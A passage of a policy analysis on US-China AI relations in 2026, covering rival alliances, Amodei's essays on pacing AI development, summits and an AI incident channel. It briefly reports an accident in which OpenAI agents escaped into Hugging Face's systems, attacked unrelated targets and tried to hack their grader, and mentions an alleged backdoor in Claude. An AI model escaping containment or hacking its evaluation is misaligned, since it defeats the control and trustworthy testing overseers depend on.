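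China's closest equivalent, the association launched in Paris in 2025, is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. The United States has blacklisted one member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which would make its participation awkward. There were also rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven most senior party leaders. He could make commitments on the government's behalf, but would need experts with him to explain them.

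The analysts disagree about where the talks should begin. Xiao thinks the most promising subjects are AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups. Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because Americans accuse China of hacking their infrastructure and copying their models. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since 2024, so it has relevant experience but could share little of it.

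These obstacles do not depend on ideology. If the organisational problem is as serious as Asia Society believes, two friendly governments would also struggle to run these talks, and politer language would not give a testing centre more power.

### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

While the governments prepared for talks, each was also recruiting other countries to its own group. The US State Department launched the American group, Pax Silica, on 12 December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the participants at the launch. *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) describes the group's purpose as countering Chinese influence.

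Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, sometimes used the language of democracy. When India joined in February, he spoke of what happens "when free people join forces", according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. But MeriTalk reported that Qatar, a monarchy without competing parties, had already joined, so the State Department's description of the members as "allied and trusted partners" is more accurate.

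Pax Silica had 24 members by 25 June, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). That week nearly three dozen countries signed an accompanying declaration that favoured growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica thus resembles Amodei's coalition in its control of supplies, but not in the parts meant to prevent disasters and repression. Its members' general opposition to strict rules gives little reason to expect a US-led coalition of democracies to write safety rules.

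China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, with the UN Secretary-General present. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries soon joined and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The organization had not yet settled who would lead it.

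The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the organization's founders include Russia, Belarus and Cuba, but also Brazil. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also names Indonesia. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, so the membership doesn't follow the line between political systems. Countries seem to have joined for investment, technology or influence.

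Premier Li Qiang proposed the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began. It therefore did not start as a response to Pax Silica, although some Americans saw it that way, according to Xiao. The proposal fits better with China's older complaint about exclusive groups. Still, two competing organisations make it harder to agree on common tests, because each power can take its preferred standards to a group that its rival has not joined. Neither organisation replaces direct talks between the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful models.

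### A summer without talks

Bessent's four to eight weeks passed without a meeting. By 3 September, when Xiao published her proposal, the dialogue still had not begun, and Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the talks.

Relations over AI had meanwhile worsened. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had achieved this by copying American models. Bessent, who was supposed to lead the talks, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude.

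Xiao feared that this cycle would undermine the dialogue before it started. The milder language she wanted might not have helped much, because the disputes she listed were about sanctions, copying and security flaws. Bureaucratic confusion could also explain the delay, and neither government has given a public reason for it.

Xiao found some encouragement in an accident during a test, when an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. She presents this as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails. It is also evidence that companies can get this kind of help without governments, since anyone can use a downloadable model without asking Beijing. A more serious accident might require information that only a government or a company could provide.

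On 16 September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks planned for that weekend, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

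## The call to slow down and two summits, September to December 2026

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days before Bessent said he was open to discussing shared risks with China. He had argued since 2024 that democracies must lead in AI, and he still thought so. But he now believed that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe, and he called on companies to slow down.

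Over the next ten weeks, Chinese officials and state media attacked the essay, the American and Chinese presidents met twice, and Washington tightened its chip controls. The harsh words and the agreements came close enough together to provide a rough test of whether the framing hinders cooperation.

### Three steps towards a slower pace

Amodei argued for slowing down because, since about the summer of 2026, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

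His other reason was the accident in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

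Neither reason involved China. The accident happened at an American company, and Amodei wrote that similar but milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He wanted companies to take enough time to make each system safe, and outside experts to confirm that they had. He was not asking companies to stop training models. When others called for a pause in 2023, he had seen little point in it, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps.

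| Step | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading company gives outside experts about the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents | Some companies may refuse unless governments require it |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress | Some forms of coordination are legally risky without government support |
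| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Each side must be able to check that the other complies |

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and suggested METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as one group that could do the work. He considered the use of these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

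Embedded evaluators could eventually help with China too, since a rival has no reason to believe in a slowdown it cannot check. But Beijing would be very unlikely to trust an American organisation that American companies had let in. It would want to choose its own evaluators, and Washington would have to decide whether to let them into laboratories whose secrets it was trying to keep from China.

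### How much time a lead can buy

As Bauschard recounts, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. He thought the Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

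This limit makes the plan depend on China. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". If the lead was six months, American companies could delay by a total of six months before China drew level. If they wanted 18 months for safety work, the lead would cover only six of them.

The United States could widen its lead by holding China back, or China could slow down as well. Amodei asked for both. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and, as Stan reports, to crack down on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in other countries.

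The two requests conflict, since controls meant to keep China behind give it less reason to slow down. Supporters of the entente argue that China would cooperate only once it had no hope of catching up. Even if they are right, the controls would have to work before the dangers arrived, and Amodei expected those within a year.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore proposes that the United States threaten to throttle Chinese AI, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. Amodei's plan would keep the controls in place during any cooperation, whereas Salib's offers Beijing something in return. However, Salib's plan resembles the exchange of chips for safety that Washington rejected in 2024. It also depends on Beijing believing both that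 the threat is serious and that the United States would drop it after a deal.

### Replies from Beijing

The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered a question about the essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson who warned against "fearmongering", also said that all parties should work together on AI, and objected to confrontation because it would disrupt global AI governance. His reply was hostile to Amodei but left room for talks between governments. Around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

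The Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and a veiled call to contain China in an editorial on 13 September. The next day it published a report with comments from three Chinese researchers, which Stan summarises.

Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, found the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but wanted to slow it down by restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had earlier that month proposed an agenda for official talks, noted that Anthropic competes with downloadable Chinese models.

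Xiao's point is fair, and it suggests how an appeal for safety can look like a bid for advantage. If Washington did everything Amodei asked, his company's Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. He also proposed limits on Anthropic itself, so this does not make his warnings insincere. But a reader in Beijing cannot easily tell a safety measure from a commercial one when the same person proposes both.

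Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. This may explain why Chinese officials would take an executive's essay so seriously, since Amodei's company looks more like part of the American state the more he says that AI will determine which governments dominate.

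The Chinese commerce ministry's view of the essay is less clear. Stan reports that the ministry called it proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" in AI, and comments that the ministry treated a personal blog post as White House policy. ABC News, however, reports the ministry's criticism as a reply to the US government. A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

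The ministry may have been answering both. But if ABC News is right, at least part of the anger that September was about an official accusation of theft rather than Amodei's description of China's political system.

### Critics in other countries

Some Western critics agreed with the Global Times that Amodei was promoting a new cold war. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of promoting one while denying it, and quoted him telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz still considered Amodei better than his rivals on safety and regulation. So people who share Amodei's worries about AI can still dislike what he says about China.

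Bauschard's criticism was more substantial, though he agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. He thought Amodei contradicted himself in the essay by warning that AI in general might escape human control while assuming that AI in China would obediently serve the state.

This is not quite fair, because Amodei's passage on China covers both possibilities. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the risk of losing control and would be dangerous even if they avoided it. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how a better model becomes a military advantage, since a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to turn software into drones. By the estimates he cites, the United States already has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although counts vary with the definition.

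He also warned that a large American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cited a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar argument about data centres in 2024. Amodei's plan is less provocative than the race they had in mind because he wanted to use some of the lead to work on safety, though Beijing would still have to trust him and the US government to do that.

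A reader's letter in The Straits Times, Singapore's main newspaper, dealt most directly with Amodei's wording. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer was equally worried that Western countries, already anxious about falling behind, might not respond to such alarm by working together.

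The letter cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. That finding fits the critics' case better than the 2018 Oxford experiment does, though the Oxford messages never described China's political system. But the writer admitted that the study was about the public, not the leaders who make decisions, and within days those leaders acted contrary to the letter's prediction.

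### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The official talks followed a separate timetable that began before the essay. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent was to lead the American side in an AI dialogue to follow up the May summit and prepare for Xi's visit to Washington in late September. One news report said the dialogue would not happen. Officials were due to meet in New York on 20 September. Both governments later referred to "the next exchange", which implies they had already held one.

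Xi arrived in Washington that week for a three-day summit, where AI was one subject among many. Trump wanted China to use its influence with Iran, with which the United States was at war, and Xi wanted an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). On 23 September, the day before the presidents' talks began, the two countries extended their trade war truce, which had been due to expire in November, by two months.

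On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China had created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed this the next day. The two texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical, but the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing called it "AI".

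Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed the new name himself. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not say this in its own announcement. Each government could evidently describe the agreement in its own words at home without endangering it, which was easier because the name did not change what either had promised. A difference in wording would matter more in a treaty that limited "superintelligence", since the two sides would have to agree on which systems it covered.

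The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and said the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought the visit's value lay in its working groups and crisis arrangements, which could make relations depend less on the two presidents getting along.

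Trump seemed less worried about AI than Xi. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What the two weeks in September can test

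The two governments announced the incident channel 13 days after the essay appeared. That is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that Beijing refuses to deal with Americans whenever a prominent one calls China authoritarian. If that were true, the summit should have failed, or at least left out AI.

It is much weaker evidence that the words did no harm, because Amodei had also asked for chip controls. Xiang complained mainly about the restrictions and Guo mainly about the tone, and their replies don't show how Beijing would have responded to either alone.

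The speaker also matters, since Chinese officials could denounce a company executive without insulting Trump, their host in Washington, who was unusually warm towards Xi. Reagan's "evil empire" speech is a better test in this respect, because Reagan himself later signed the missile treaty.

Both presidents had strong reasons to make the summit a success. Journalists were already reporting that AI was on the agenda when Guo answered the question about Amodei. By September, officials on both sides had a trade truce, a visit and probably much of the text to protect, and an essay could have undone that in two weeks only by causing enormous offence.

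Incident warnings are also the kind of cooperation that hostile language is least likely to prevent. Amodei's plan was meant to limit the pace of AI, but the agreement contained no such limit, so we have no evidence about whether Beijing would have rejected one because of how he described China.

The essay could even have helped. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* presents the agreement as following weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people, and Amodei was one of the most prominent. Publicity about the dangers may have made it easier for both presidents to announce something on AI. Any such effect would have come from his warnings about the technology, not from his calling China authoritarian.

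Trump's remark about guardrails is the most direct evidence from September that the framing of AI limited cooperation. He described AI as a race that the United States must keep winning, and did not mention democracy. But the framing may not have caused the policy, because Trump doubted that AI was dangerous and so had little reason to want guardrails anyway.

### New chip rules before Shenzhen

Bessent described his aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were to meet again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would keep competing, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology.

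He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", acknowledging the difference between the political systems without ranking them. An American official could evidently cite that difference publicly as a reason to talk, whereas Amodei had cited it as a reason to stay ahead.

On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Anthropic had called such rentals a loophole in May, and in September Amodei had asked Washington to deal with them. The presidents met on 19 November.

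This test differed from the one in September, when a private citizen had proposed restrictions, because the US government had now imposed some just before its president was due to ask China for cooperation. The meeting went ahead, and Bessent announced afterwards that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI.

Remarks Bessent made to CNBC may help explain why the restrictions did not spoil the meeting. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If he was right, American chips mattered less to Beijing than they had at the Geneva talks in 2024. The limits on rented computing power could still hurt companies that depended on it.

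Walking out over chips would also have put China's unfinished trade business with the United States at risk. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two countries still had to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other and decide the future of their trade truce. These matters seemed likely to wait for another Trump-Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

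The November restrictions are some evidence that export controls do not always prevent agreements on AI. They don't show that controls are harmless, because Beijing may have judged that other interests mattered more that week. It may also respond later, as it did with its ban on mineral exports in December 2024.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but he gave slightly different accounts of it in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He then said both sides agreed not to launch a major military operation without a human involved.

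A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not a rule about launching major operations, because a human commander would have ordered the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" over nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control.

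The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, while this agreement covers other major uses of force and goes further than anything Washington and Beijing had previously said together about military AI. As in the Lima statement, each side promises something it has good reason to do anyway. Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance.

He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. This combination is more informative than the one in September because the person who talked about staying ahead was also responsible for the dialogue with China, which shows that one official can hold both positions. But he spoke after the presidents had agreed, so his remarks don't show how such language affects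 a negotiation in progress.

The governments had promised a separate AI dialogue for November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted that meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. It is unclear whether their experts also met separately or produced anything.

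Nearly two months after announcing the incident channel, the governments had also still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Officials may have written these rules in private. But until both sides know what they must report, a government can keep quiet about an accident and claim that it didn't have to report it.

### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which mainly proposed American laws, including risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He still opposed a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up the incident channel and encouraging further cooperation with China.

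He also summarised his third step differently. In September he had written that democratic governments should "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". In November he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He now named a country instead of a type of government, and he sounded less doubtful about the attempt. The conflict between his two requests was also plainer, because he put both in the same sentence.

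The change may mean little, since he was summarising a long essay in a few words. If he did become more hopeful, the September summit is a likely reason. People who want democracies to lead in AI can evidently welcome practical cooperation with Beijing once governments have arranged it.

The first two steps had made some progress by then. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar arrangements for the whole industry. The wider plan was less popular. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

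Even a domestic speed limit could soon depend on China. Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version. A company could keep working with older models during the wait, so it would not lose the whole period. But in the worst case, three waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months, which could be the entire American lead. After that, by Amodei's own rule, the United States could keep its speed limit only if China accepted one too.
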